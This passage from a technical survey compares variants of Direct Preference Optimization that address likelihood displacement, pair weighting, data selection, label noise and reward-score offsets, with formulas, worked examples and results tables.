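Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) proposed DPO-Positive, or DPOP, in *Smaug*. It subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response has become less likely than it was under the reference policy. With ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ for the log-ratios of the whole responses and κ for the penalty coefficient, the loss is

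L_DPOP = −log σ(β[ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ − κ · max(0, −ρ⁺)])

In the earlier example of displacement, the log-ratios were −5 for the chosen response and −15 for the rejected one, so the margin was 10 and the DPO loss at β = 0.1 was 0.313. With κ = 2, the penalty is 2 × 5 = 10, which cancels the margin. The bracket is then zero and the loss is 0.693, the same as before training, so widening the margin while making the chosen response less likely has not reduced the loss.

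While ρ⁺ is negative, the bracket equals (1 + κ)ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, so d⁺ = (1 + κ)d⁻. Once the chosen response is back at its reference probability, the penalty vanishes and the loss is plain DPO again. With κ = 2 the ratio is 3, which is high enough in the gradient example to make the rejected response more likely too. Because the penalty is inside the sigmoid, a low enough rejected log-ratio can offset it. If the chosen log-ratio stays at −5 and the rejected one falls to −35, the bracket is 20 and the loss is only 0.127. DPOP produced worse answers than MixDPO in the comparison mentioned earlier.

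Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, put the anchor outside the sigmoid instead:

L = L_DPO − α · log π(y⁺ | x) / |y⁺|

The added term is the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen response, averaged over its |y⁺| tokens. It adds α/|y⁺| to d⁺ and leaves d⁻ unchanged. With α = 1, β = 0.1 and a 200-token response, the addition is 0.005, while DPO's multiplier starts at 0.05. The added term is therefore weak at first and matters more as DPO's multiplier shrinks. If the gradients in the example kept their lengths and angle, the chosen response's likelihood would stop falling at a margin of about 17, and the rejected response's would start rising at about 30.

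Pang and colleagues tested the loss on reasoning problems with Llama-2-70B-Chat. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the model wrote 30 solutions to each training problem. They paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that did not, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. They used similar methods for ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH (competition problems). The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly after one round of training.

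| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Supervised, chosen responses only | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

On GSM8K, the chosen responses lost probability under plain DPO and gained it with the extra term, which also improved the answers. On ARC-Challenge and MATH, their log-probability rose slightly even under plain DPO. The term still added 5.3 points on MATH, so preventing a fall in probability can't be the whole explanation there. Supervised training alone produced most of that gain. Supervised training followed by DPO was no substitute for the term, scoring 60.3% on GSM8K and 10.5% on MATH.

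Further rounds, each using new solutions from the latest model, raised the GSM8K score to 78.0%, then 81.1%, then 81.6%. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round instead gave 74.8%.

In these experiments, the model had written nearly all of the chosen responses itself, and a checker had confirmed their final answers. Pang and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the term is necessary when the responses come from other models, or how well the method would work on requests with no clear best answer. In those cases, the term pulls the model towards imitating whoever wrote the chosen response, even if that response was only the better of two poor ones. Filtering the pairs worked better in the refusal experiment, which is another reason not to treat the term as the default fix. It is easy to use, though, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the setting that adds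 it to DPO in TRL, an open-source training library.

### Shrinking the push against the rejected response

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a number f between 0 and 1:

L = −log σ(β[ρ⁺ − f · ρ⁻])

This makes d⁻ equal to f times d⁺. They compare one small step of this loss with one small step of DPO from the same model. The chosen response's log-probability ends up higher than under DPO by an amount proportional to

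(1 − f) · ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩

The cost appears in a smoothed count of the pairs with a positive margin. Compared with DPO, this count changes in proportion to

(1 − f) · (⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁻‖²)

which is negative unless the chosen gradient is unusually long. In other words, a smaller f protects the chosen response better but separates the pair more slowly. On the UltraFeedback test set, with a supervised Llama 3-8B, the first quantity was positive for 71.4% of pairs and the second was negative for 81.7%. An f above 1 would help only where the inner product is negative. When they tried f = 1.05 on all pairs, the model soon wrote unreadable text.

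Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B were each trained with ten fixed values of f from 0.5 to 0.95, and with six schedules that moved f towards or away from 1 during training. On MT-Bench, 7 of these 16 settings beat DPO for Llama and 3 did for Qwen. Low values were clearly worse. At f = 0.5, Llama scored 6.12 against DPO's 6.51, and Qwen scored 6.15 against 6.88. The best settings scored 6.74 for Llama and 7.04 for Qwen, but they were different for the two models, and picking the best of 16 on an 80-question test favours runs that scored well by chance.

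Making chosen responses more likely does not necessarily improve quality. At f = 0.95, perplexity on chosen responses from the test set was 4.5 with DPO-Shift and 19.0 with DPO, but the MT-Bench score was slightly below DPO's for Llama and equal to it for Qwen. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so lower is better. Yang and colleagues also report higher win rates than DPO when f is close to 1. However, their judge model saw the dataset's reference answer and was told to consider how close each response came to it, so the comparison partly measured similarity to that answer.

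A fixed f weakens the push on every rejected response, including those that the model still writes often. Mouiche and Bahi weaken it only for responses that are already unlikely, where the theory of squeezing predicts the most damage. Their method, Gate-DPO, replaces f with a gate that depends on the rejected response's current probability:

g = σ(a(s − τ))

Here s is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, τ is a threshold and a sets how sharply the gate closes. With the paper's settings of τ = 0.10 and a = 50, a response with s = 0.2 gets a gate of 0.99, so its update is almost the same as in DPO. At s = 0.02 the gate is 0.02. A second version uses τ = 0.005 and sets s to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, so that a few very unlikely tokens can trigger the gate. Even at s = 0, this gate is σ(−0.25) ≈ 0.44, so it never reduces the push below about 44% of its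 full strength.

The gate also acts indirectly by slowing the growth of the quantity inside the sigmoid. The loss then takes longer to level off, so the chosen response keeps receiving a useful push. Mouiche and Bahi directly measured how this push fades, and the gates slowed the fading in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset.

For Pythia-410M, trained on dialogue preferences, they measured changes in log-probability relative to the supervised model:

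| Loss | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gate-DPO, 10th percentile | 8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

DPO-Shift barely helped here. Gate-DPO protected both the chosen and the unrelated responses, but its margin was about 40% smaller than DPO's. Cal-DPO did nearly as well without a gate, by adding terms that pull each implicit reward towards a fixed target, so much of the benefit seems to come from limiting how large the margin can grow.

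Gate-DPO made the chosen responses more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. Likelihood displacement under plain DPO varied in severity, however. With LLaMA-7B, plain DPO lowered the chosen log-probability by only 0.06 on one dataset and raised it by 1.13 on the other.

There is little evidence that the gated version gives better answers. Two judge models preferred it in all 32 comparisons that Mouiche and Bahi ran, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%. But every comparison used the same 30 prompts, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than 32 independent results would be. Mouiche and Bahi left AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench to future work.

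### Reward calibration

With DPOP, DPO-Shift or Gate-DPO, somebody has to choose a coefficient or a threshold, and the right value depends on the pair. Chen and colleagues calculate the balance from the gradients instead. If the cosine similarity c between the two gradients is positive, the chosen response does not fall and the rejected one does not rise as long as

c · ‖g⁻‖/‖g⁺‖ ≤ d⁺/d⁻ ≤ (1/c) · ‖g⁻‖/‖g⁺‖

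They call this range the disentanglement band. In the running example, c is 0.8 and the length ratio is 5/3, so the limits are 1.33 and 2.08. The band narrows as c approaches 1, so any remedy of this kind has only a small range to work in when the two responses are nearly identical for the model.

The method, reward calibration, targets the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale, where d⁺/d⁻ equals ‖g⁻‖/‖g⁺‖. It divides this target ratio by the current ratio and takes the square root, then multiplies the chosen gradient by the result and divides the rejected gradient by it. This changes the gradients but not the value of the loss. Computing the full gradient lengths for every pair would take too much computation, so the method estimates them from the output layer or the last trainable adapter and smooths the estimates over recent steps.

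The next table shows the relative changes from one small step on the example pair under each loss, assuming the same σ factor for all losses.

| Loss | d⁺/d⁻ | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | −3 | −13 | +10 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 1.05 | −2.4 | −11.8 | +9.4 |
| Reward calibration | 1.67 | +2.3 | −3.9 | +6.2 |
| Gate-DPO, gate at 0.44 | 2.27 | +3.7 | +1.0 | +2.7 |
| DPOP, κ = 2, while ρ⁺ < 0 | 3 | +15 | +11 | +4 |

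For this pair, the margin grows more slowly with every gain in the chosen response's likelihood. The Gate-DPO row may also explain why the rejected responses became slightly more likely in some of the LLaMA-7B runs. When the gate is nearly closed, raising the likelihood of the chosen response can also raise that of the rejected one.

Chen and colleagues added calibration to seven losses and trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback. The runs stayed inside the band more often, but the average score on six knowledge, reasoning and maths benchmarks usually changed little. In 12 of the 14 comparisons, the change was between −0.05 and +1.33 points, with a mean of about 0.24.

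The other two comparisons, both on Mistral-7B, show very large gains of 12.18 points for DPO and 19.81 for DDRO, a loss that scores the two responses separately. I would not rely on the DPO figure, because without calibration the DPO and DDRO models have identical scores, to two decimal places, on three of the benchmarks. The DDRO model had plainly broken down, scoring zero on both maths tests, but the DPO model scored a normal 37.6% on GSM8K. An error in evaluating or reporting the DPO run seems more likely than a collapse that left its arithmetic intact.

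The best evidence that calibration improves answers comes from a smaller model, Pythia-2.8B. On AlpacaEval 2 prompts, a judge gave the calibrated DPO version a win rate of 70.6% against the uncalibrated baseline. Calibrating a loss that already kept the chosen and rejected responses apart gave a win rate of 51.4%. Calibration seems worth trying where DPO visibly lowers the likelihood of the chosen responses, and it adds only about 0.4 hours to an 11-hour run on Mistral-7B.

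### Changing the penalty for drift

The DPO derivation starts from a KL penalty on drift from the reference policy. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, look for the cause of displacement in that penalty. They replace it with a sum over all responses,

D_f = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · f(t), where t = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

The function f, unrelated to the coefficient in DPO-Shift, sets the cost of changing a response's probability by a factor of t. KL corresponds to f(t) = t log t. Repeating the DPO derivation with another f gives the loss

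L = −log σ(β f′(t⁺) − β f′(t⁻))

where f′ is the slope of f. For KL the slope is log t + 1, the ones cancel, and DPO comes back. Earlier work had required f to be convex. Pipano and colleagues show that the derivation also works for nonconvex functions. As long as the slope has a limit at zero, the test is whether it goes to minus infinity as t approaches zero. This ensures that the best policy gives every response some probability, which the derivation needs.

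They then prove that the resulting loss would be the same if the penalty covered only the responses in the dataset. This narrower penalty lets the policy move probability to a better response outside the dataset without being penalised. Suppose such a response exists, as it nearly always does when the dataset has only two responses to the prompt, and f has a unique global minimum at t = c ≤ 1. Then every optimal policy under the narrower penalty gives each response in the dataset, chosen or rejected, at most c times its reference probability.

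For KL, c is 1/e, or about 0.37, so both responses must lose at least 63% of their probability. To avoid forcing a fall, f must have its minimum at t = 1 or above. Pipano and colleagues call such functions displacement-resistant. The condition is necessary, but they have not shown it to be sufficient. With c = 1, for instance, the bound no longer forces the probabilities to fall, but it still allows them to.

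The paper proposes a loss called SquaredPO, which uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, a function with its minimum at 1. Its slope is (log t)/t, so the loss resembles DPO with each response's β divided by that response's t. When a response becomes less likely, its effective β rises. At β = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, DPO's σ factor drops to 0.12 only when the margin reaches 200. SquaredPO's σ factor drops to 0.12 when the rejected log-ratio is about −3.9, if the chosen response hasn't moved. This earlier drop probably accounts for much of the reduction in displacement. The loss still allows displacement, since it is close to zero for a pair with log-ratios of −5 (chosen) and −15 (rejected).

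They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to compare its summaries with those of the starting model. The win rates were:

| Passes over the data | SquaredPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but much less than under DPO. Of those that fell during the first pass, 99.6% kept falling in every later pass under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. After long training, SquaredPO's better likelihoods came with much better summaries, but DPO after one pass had the highest win rate in the table. The one-pass models also scored almost the same on AlpacaEval 2 (29.2% for SquaredPO, 29.6% for DPO) and MT-Bench.

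SquaredPO has the practical advantage of adding no coefficient. Pipano and colleagues did not tune β for it, so it might do better than these figures suggest. However, a β of 0.01 lets DPO drift a lot, and stopping early would have prevented most of the damage in this experiment. Comparing SquaredPO with DPO at several larger values of β would show how much of the benefit comes from the new penalty.

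### Is the rejected response worth learning from?

If the push against rejected responses causes so much trouble, one could train on the good responses alone. Sarangi and Sinha (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, ask when this is the better choice. They consider responses that either succeed or fail, and compare supervised training on the successes with a loss that adds a contrast between successes and failures:

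L = max(0, δ − (ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)) − λ · log π(y⁺ | x)

The first term is a hinge, which has zero gradient once the margin reaches δ. The second is an anchor like the one Pang and colleagues used. The analysis assumes unlimited data and a policy that can take any form.

Suppose the model gives two answers a probability of one half each, and the answers succeed 80% and 40% of the time. Training on successes multiplies each probability by the success rate and rescales, so the odds become 2 to 1 and the better answer gets 67%. Further supervised training on the same data can't improve on this, because the weaker answer supplies a third of the successes. With δ = 1.5 and no anchor, the contrast raises the odds to e^1.5, or about 4.5 to 1, and the better answer gets 82%. An anchor pulls the result back towards 67%.

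With δ = 0.5, the contrast alone gives the better answer a probability of only 62%, and adding the anchor leaves it between 62% and 67%. The combined loss is then worse than training on successes, whatever λ is. Sarangi and Sinha prove that this happens in the two-answer case whenever δ is below the logarithm of the ratio of the success rates, here 0.69. They also prove that the combined loss beats training only on successes if δ and λ are both large enough and the successful answers differ in how reliably they succeed. These results treat a whole response as a single choice. For processes with several decisions, where the loss contrasts individual steps, Sarangi and Sinha construct a case in which training on successes does better at every δ and finite λ.

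In this theory, the contrast adds nothing if each answer is either always right or always wrong, because training on successes already removes all the wrong answers. Yet Pang and colleagues used this kind of reward, and adding DPO to supervised training raised the GSM8K score from 65.2% to 73.1%. A real model has to apply what it learns to new problems. When Pang and colleagues trained on correct solutions alone, the probability of incorrect solutions rose almost as much as that of correct ones, since the two share most of their wording. The rejected solutions gave the model information about the difference that the correct ones did not.

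Sarangi and Sinha tested their predictions on document retrieval, where a BART model writes short phrases that identify passages and a separate model scores the passages for relevance. They report average scores separately for sampled outputs and for outputs found by searching for the most likely phrases. Sampled outputs from their earliest checkpoint averaged 0.530. Training that checkpoint on successes raised the average to 0.647, and training it with the combined hinge loss raised it to 0.684. DPO lowered the average to 0.490, and DPO with a supervised term lowered it to 0.527.

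The methods ranked differently when scored on their most likely outputs. Starting from the middle checkpoint, training only on successes lowered this score from 0.438 to 0.417, while DPO with a supervised term raised it to 0.474 and the hinge loss raised it to 0.486. Success-only training made good outputs more common but did not rank them better. DPO improved the ranking even where it made the average sample worse. Rejected responses were therefore most useful for improving which output the model ranked first, and they improved the average sample only when the loss combined them with a suitable margin and anchor.

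## Weighting whole preference pairs

A pair weight scales the gradient terms for the chosen and rejected responses by the same factor. In the earlier example, a small DPO step changes the pair's log-probabilities by −3 (chosen) and −13 (rejected). A weight of 0.2 reduces these changes to −0.6 and −2.6, so the chosen response still becomes less likely, but more slowly. Unlike an anchor term, a pair weight can reduce displacement only by down-weighting the pairs that cause it.

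Filtering is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1, as when Razin and colleagues kept only the pairs with the lowest CHES scores. Weighting affects training mainly through the differences in weight between pairs. Giving every pair a weight of one half is much like halving the learning rate, and the common optimiser Adam largely cancels that effect. A weighting scheme therefore needs a criterion for giving some pairs more weight than others. An external reward model can provide one, but the methods below use the probabilities of the model being trained, the difficulty of the pair or the chance that its label is wrong.

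### Favouring what the model would write

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, give less weight to pairs that the current model would be unlikely to write. They imagine repeatedly sampling pairs of responses from the current model and keeping only the pairs already in the dataset. These pairs would appear in proportion to their probability under the model, π(y⁺ | x) · π(y⁻ | x), so weighting the original pairs by this product should imitate on-policy training without any sampling.

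The raw product is useless for long responses. Two 200-token responses with a probability of one half per token would get a weight of about 10⁻¹²⁰. WPO uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead:

w(x, y) = exp((1/|y|) Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

The pair weight is a = w(x, y⁺) · w(x, y⁻), which is 0.25 in this example. Training treats it as a constant.

Even the model's own samples can get low weights if the prompt allows many continuations. The default version of WPO corrects for this by dividing each token's probability by Σ_v π(v)², the average probability of a token drawn from the model at that position. Suppose the next-token probabilities are always 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the divisor is 0.54. A long sampled response would have a weight of about 0.45 without the correction and 0.83 with it.

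*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that WPO's weight is not a proper off-policy correction. A proper correction would divide the current model's probability of a response by the probability under the model that wrote it, because responses the source model favours are already over-represented in the data. WPO's weight is correct only if the source model was equally likely to write any response. The objection is sound, but the source model's probabilities are usually unavailable when a dataset mixes responses from GPT-4 and other models. WPO is best understood as a heuristic that favours text the current model is likely to write.

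Zhou and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from other models, and on a hybrid set of each model's own samples and GPT-4 Turbo's answers. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over five runs, and the percentage of GSM8K maths problems solved.

| Model and data | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, WPO | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, WPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
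| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 20.6 | 24.4 | 30.2 | 32.6 |
| Mistral-7B, hybrid | 37.9 | 42.0 | 32.2 | 30.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 28.2 | 33.8 | 74.7 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, hybrid | 44.2 | 45.8 | 75.1 | 66.7 |

WPO won more comparisons than DPO in every setting, but did worse on maths in three of the four. Better data helped more than better weights, since plain DPO on the hybrid set easily beat WPO on UltraFeedback. On Mistral-7B with UltraFeedback, WPO scored 22.0% without the correction for open-ended prompts, so the correction accounts for more than half of the gain.

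The choice of loss can matter as much as the weights. On the same data, IPO, the squared-error loss, scored 25.0% without weights and 29.4% with them. Weighting raised SimPO's score only from 21.5% to 21.9%.

Zhou and colleagues also tried weighting each pair by the probability of only one of its responses. Using only the rejected response worked about as well as full WPO, while using only the chosen response was worse than plain DPO in most settings. This fits the theory of squeezing, in which pushing down an already unlikely response does the most damage. Like Gate-DPO, WPO reduces that push, but it does so by down-weighting the whole pair, which also weakens the push on the chosen response. The weighting may also explain why WPO held steady over five epochs while DPO deteriorated sharply after two, since a pair's weight shrinks as training makes its rejected response less likely.

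### WPO in speech synthesis

*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* tests WPO outside chat. Two speech models, CosyVoice and GPT-SoVITS, were trained to prefer expert speech to their own output. The expert speech was either real recordings or the output of a stronger synthesiser, Qwen3-TTS. The word error rate is the percentage of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong, so lower is better. The last two columns show the average per-token change in the log-probability of expert speech.

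| Model and expert | Error before | Error, DPO | Error, WPO | Expert likelihood, DPO | Expert likelihood, WPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, recordings | 3.87 | 4.59 | 4.81 | −0.348 | −0.295 |
| CosyVoice, Qwen3-TTS | 3.87 | 3.27 | 3.22 | −0.318 | −0.270 |
| GPT-SoVITS, recordings | 9.50 | 18.12 | 13.03 | −0.685 | −0.030 |
| GPT-SoVITS, Qwen3-TTS | 9.50 | 7.54 | 7.59 | −0.033 | −0.027 |

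WPO reduced the displacement in every row but never removed it, as one would expect of a weight applied to whole pairs. Its error rate was clearly lower than DPO's only for GPT-SoVITS trained on recordings. On a second test set, DPO had a lower error rate than WPO in three of the four settings. APO-zero and NCA, two losses that score the chosen and rejected responses separately, raised the likelihood of expert speech in all four settings. With CosyVoice and real recordings, they lowered the error rate to about 3.7%. Their error rates also stayed below 3.8% when β was reduced to 0.01, while DPO's rose to 29.8% and WPO's to 25.6%.

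WPO had less to correct here than in chat because the rejected responses were the speech model's own samples. Zhou and colleagues had found that most of WPO's benefit came from down-weighting rejected responses that the model being trained was unlikely to generate.

Every method in the comparison, including DPO, also weighted each pair by 4s(1 − s), so the comparison does not test any method without this extra weight. The score s compares the per-token likelihood of the chosen speech with that of the model's own sample, so the weight favours chosen speech that is moderately familiar to the model. In a separate test, constant weights did as well or better. DPO's error rate was 4.1% with constant weights and 4.3% with the extra weighting.

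### Dropping the pairs a model cannot learn

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some pairs are too difficult for a model and make it worse. They define a pair's difficulty by its learned step, the point in training after which the gap between the two implicit rewards stays above 0.4. They measured this on 300 held-out pairs in 40 runs, using four models and different samples of the training data. The models learned the pairs in much the same order each time.

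Checking every pair after every update would be far too slow for a whole dataset. Their method, Selective DPO, uses a cheaper estimate:

1. Split the data randomly in half, train a model with DPO on each half, and compute its loss on the pairs in the other half.
2. Repeat with two more random splits, so that each pair has three losses from models that never trained on it, and average them.
3. Train the final model on the pairs with the lowest average loss, from easiest to hardest.

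This estimate had a correlation of about 0.93 with the learned step. Computing it takes six extra training runs, each on half the data, which is as much computation as three full runs.

When Gao and colleagues trained models on all the pairs in order from easy to hard, performance rose and then fell. Training on only the easy pairs worked about as well in random order as in sorted order, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones. The best share of pairs to keep grew with model size, from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. This is their main evidence that a pair's difficulty depends on the model's capacity.

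Selective DPO, using the easiest half of UltraFeedback, reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.1% on AlpacaEval 2 with Mistral-7B, compared with 15.1% for DPO and 24.4% for WPO. The gap to DPO is probably overstated, because Gao and colleagues took the DPO figure from an earlier paper, while Zhou and colleagues got 20.6% from DPO with the same starting model and dataset. The two sources differ even more on IPO, at 11.8% and 25.0%. Differences in tuning can evidently affect results as much as the gains reported for these methods.

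Selective DPO also scored below DPO on GSM8K with all four models tested. The worst case was Mistral-7B, which scored 14.5%, compared with 30.4% for DPO and 40.7% before preference training. Part of that drop came from correct answers in the wrong format. The filter also removes much of the training data that would preserve maths skill, because maths problems are often among the difficult pairs. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%.

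### The case for keeping only hard pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, give nearly the opposite advice. They use a preference-trained model to compute the implicit reward of each response, keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and train a different model on those pairs.

The two methods use different names for difficulty, but apart from the choice of scoring model, both rank pairs by the implicit reward gap. Gao and colleagues keep pairs with a low loss, which are those with a large gap because the loss is −log σ of the gap. Qi and colleagues keep the pairs with the smallest gaps. They rank by the signed gap, so they first select the pairs that the scoring model ranks backwards.

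They argue that hard pairs provide a stronger training signal because the σ factor in the DPO gradient is larger when the gap is small. This is true when the gap is measured on the model being trained, but their gaps come from another model. At the start of training, the new model's margins are all zero, so every pair has the same σ factor. A pair with a reversed label also produces a large gradient, so a large gradient is not necessarily useful.

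In their experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the selected 10% did about as well on AlpacaEval 2 as one trained on all the data, or better:

| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Smallest-gap 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Skywork | 18.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 18.7 | 18.6 | 19.9 |

Training on a random 10% of the pairs scored within 1.5 points of training on the full dataset, and choosing the 10% by gap added only about one point. The main practical benefit is speed. On Skywork, scoring, selection and training together took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for training on the full dataset.

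Qi and colleagues also report beating Selective DPO, but they describe it as selecting pairs with a large policy margin and low reward-model uncertainty, which is not the procedure above. They used only 10% of the data for it, and Gao and colleagues had found that keeping too few pairs, and so only the very easiest, hurts performance.

### What might reconcile the two

Hard pairs include both correctly labelled examples of difficult tasks and mislabelled examples. Gao and colleagues looked at examples from a small dataset, scored with Mistral-7B. Around the 60th percentile of difficulty, the labels were correct but the tasks required long addition or translation from Japanese to Filipino. Among the hardest pairs, some labels were plainly wrong. In one, the prompt was a multiple-choice question, and the label preferred an enthusiastic paragraph about passports to the response "Yes."

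A stronger model or a cleaner dataset should therefore benefit more from hard pairs. A result from Qi and colleagues suggests that the very hardest pairs are poor data. When they trained reward models on the 10% of SHP pairs with the smallest gap, accuracy on a standard benchmark was 0.706, but with the smallest 5% it was only 0.628. That 5% still contained about 19,000 pairs, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain the drop.

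The right use of a hard pair may also depend on the loss. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* treats a pair as hard when its two responses have similar ratings. Plain DPO gave better results when it trained on pairs with large rating differences. The paper's method, MixDPO, first runs DPO on those pairs, then does supervised training on the chosen responses of the rest. In UltraFeedback, the rest are the 7,387 pairs with a rating difference below 0.5. In terms of the general loss, a hard pair has a pair weight of zero but keeps its anchor term. This goes beyond weighting, because it changes the balance between the chosen and rejected responses.

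However, a small rating difference is not the same as a high held-out loss. Gao and colleagues found that rating differences overlapped heavily between their easy, medium and difficult groups. Neither paper includes a fair test of the two policies, which would involve scoring one dataset with both kinds of scoring model, then training the same model on equal-sized easy, middle and hard slices.

### Discounting labels that may be wrong

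Conservative DPO, a variant from DPO's inventors, assumes that each label is wrong with some probability ε. Write u for the margin multiplied by β. The loss applies label smoothing, which mixes the recorded preference with its reverse:

L = −(1 − ε) log σ(u) − ε log σ(−u)

Label smoothing replaces the factor σ(−u) in DPO's gradient with σ(−u) − ε. The gradient reaches zero when u = log((1 − ε)/ε), about 2.2 for ε = 0.1, and changes sign beyond that point. This prevents extreme confidence but does little to single out wrong labels, because it subtracts the same ε from every pair's factor.

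Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, propose a loss that does treat pairs differently. Dr. DPO replaces the average of the DPO losses with

L = −β′ log E[exp(h/β′)], where h = log σ(u)

The expectation is over preference pairs, and β′ is a new coefficient. Differentiating gives each pair a weight of exp(h/β′) divided by its average over pairs. At the default β′ = 1, the numerator is σ(u), the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. A pair counts less when this probability is lower. The next table compares the resulting pushes, leaving out Dr. DPO's division by the average.

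| u | DPO | Smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

DPO's largest updates come from pairs the model ranks wrongly, while Dr. DPO's come from pairs the model is uncertain about. A smaller β′ more sharply reduces the weight of pairs whose labels disagree with the model's ranking. For two pairs with h = −0.1 and h = −1, the weights are 1.42 and 0.58 at β′ = 1, but almost exactly 2 and 0 at β′ = 0.1.

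Wu and colleagues present this as distributionally robust optimisation, which normally trains against the worst case among datasets close to the real one. Their formula instead favours the nearby dataset on which the model already has the lowest loss. That makes sense if high losses mostly come from wrong labels. But the weights can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that the model hasn't learned yet, and they are all equal at the start of training. The model therefore has to learn the general pattern from the noisy data before the method can discount the exceptions.

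To test it, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of a dialogue dataset's pairs and trained Pythia-2.8B. Accuracy is the percentage of test pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the dataset's chosen response. The comparison includes rDPO, which corrects the loss for an assumed rate of flipped labels.

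| Loss | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| Conservative DPO | 63.5 | 55.3 | 51.5 | 45.7 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO had the highest figure in every column. Its advantage even when no labels were deliberately flipped may mean that the original labels were already noisy, as Wu and colleagues suggest. The win rates need some caution, though, because Dr. DPO's win rate rose by five points when 40% of the labels were flipped, while its accuracy fell by more than seven. Wrong labels should not improve a model's answers, so something other than resistance to noise must be affecting the win rate.

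Random flips are also easier to detect than real mistakes, because they reverse obvious preferences as often as close ones, and a reversed obvious preference is easy to spot. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people mostly disagree about close pairs, where a wrong label is hard to tell from a right one. On UltraFeedback's own labels, Gao and colleagues found that smoothing changed DPO's length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 15.2% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 17.7% for Llama-3-8B. Using a reward model to find and reverse suspect labels raised the two scores to 15.4% and 19.1%. Weighting a whole pair also can't isolate a fault within one response, which token-level weighting aims to do.

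## Adding reward scores to preference pairs

A preference dataset gives two pairs the same label even when the responses in one pair are much further apart in quality. Suppose a reward model scores the responses 0.1 apart in one pair and 4 apart in another. Under Bradley–Terry, a rater would prefer the higher-scored response 52.5% of the time in the first pair and 98.2% of the time in the second.

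If many raters judge a pair and a fraction p prefer the chosen response, the average DPO loss is lowest when the difference in implicit reward equals log(p/(1 − p)). This difference is 0.1 for the first pair and 4 for the second, which correspond to log-ratio margins of 1 and 40 at β = 0.1. With a single verdict, p is 1 and the loss has no minimum, so DPO pushes both margins up without limit. Reward scores can provide a finite target for each margin.

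A preference label also doesn't show how good each response is in absolute terms. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a pair may contain two good responses, two poor ones, or one of each. It makes sense to imitate both responses in the first case and neither in the second. The reward gap doesn't distinguish these two cases either, since scores of 9 and 8 have the same gap as scores of 2 and 1.

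### Requiring a larger margin for a larger gap

DPO with an offset subtracts an amount that grows with the reward gap from the quantity inside the sigmoid. Write Δ for the gap and u for β times the margin. In its simplest form the loss is

L = −log σ(u − cΔ)

where c sets how much the scores count. In terms of the general loss from the first section, each pair now has its own target margin, m = cΔ.

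Viano and colleagues derive this loss from the RLHF objective and call their version RDPO. They suppose that the reward to maximise is the rater's hidden reward r plus β/β₁ times the recorded score s. The best policy is then

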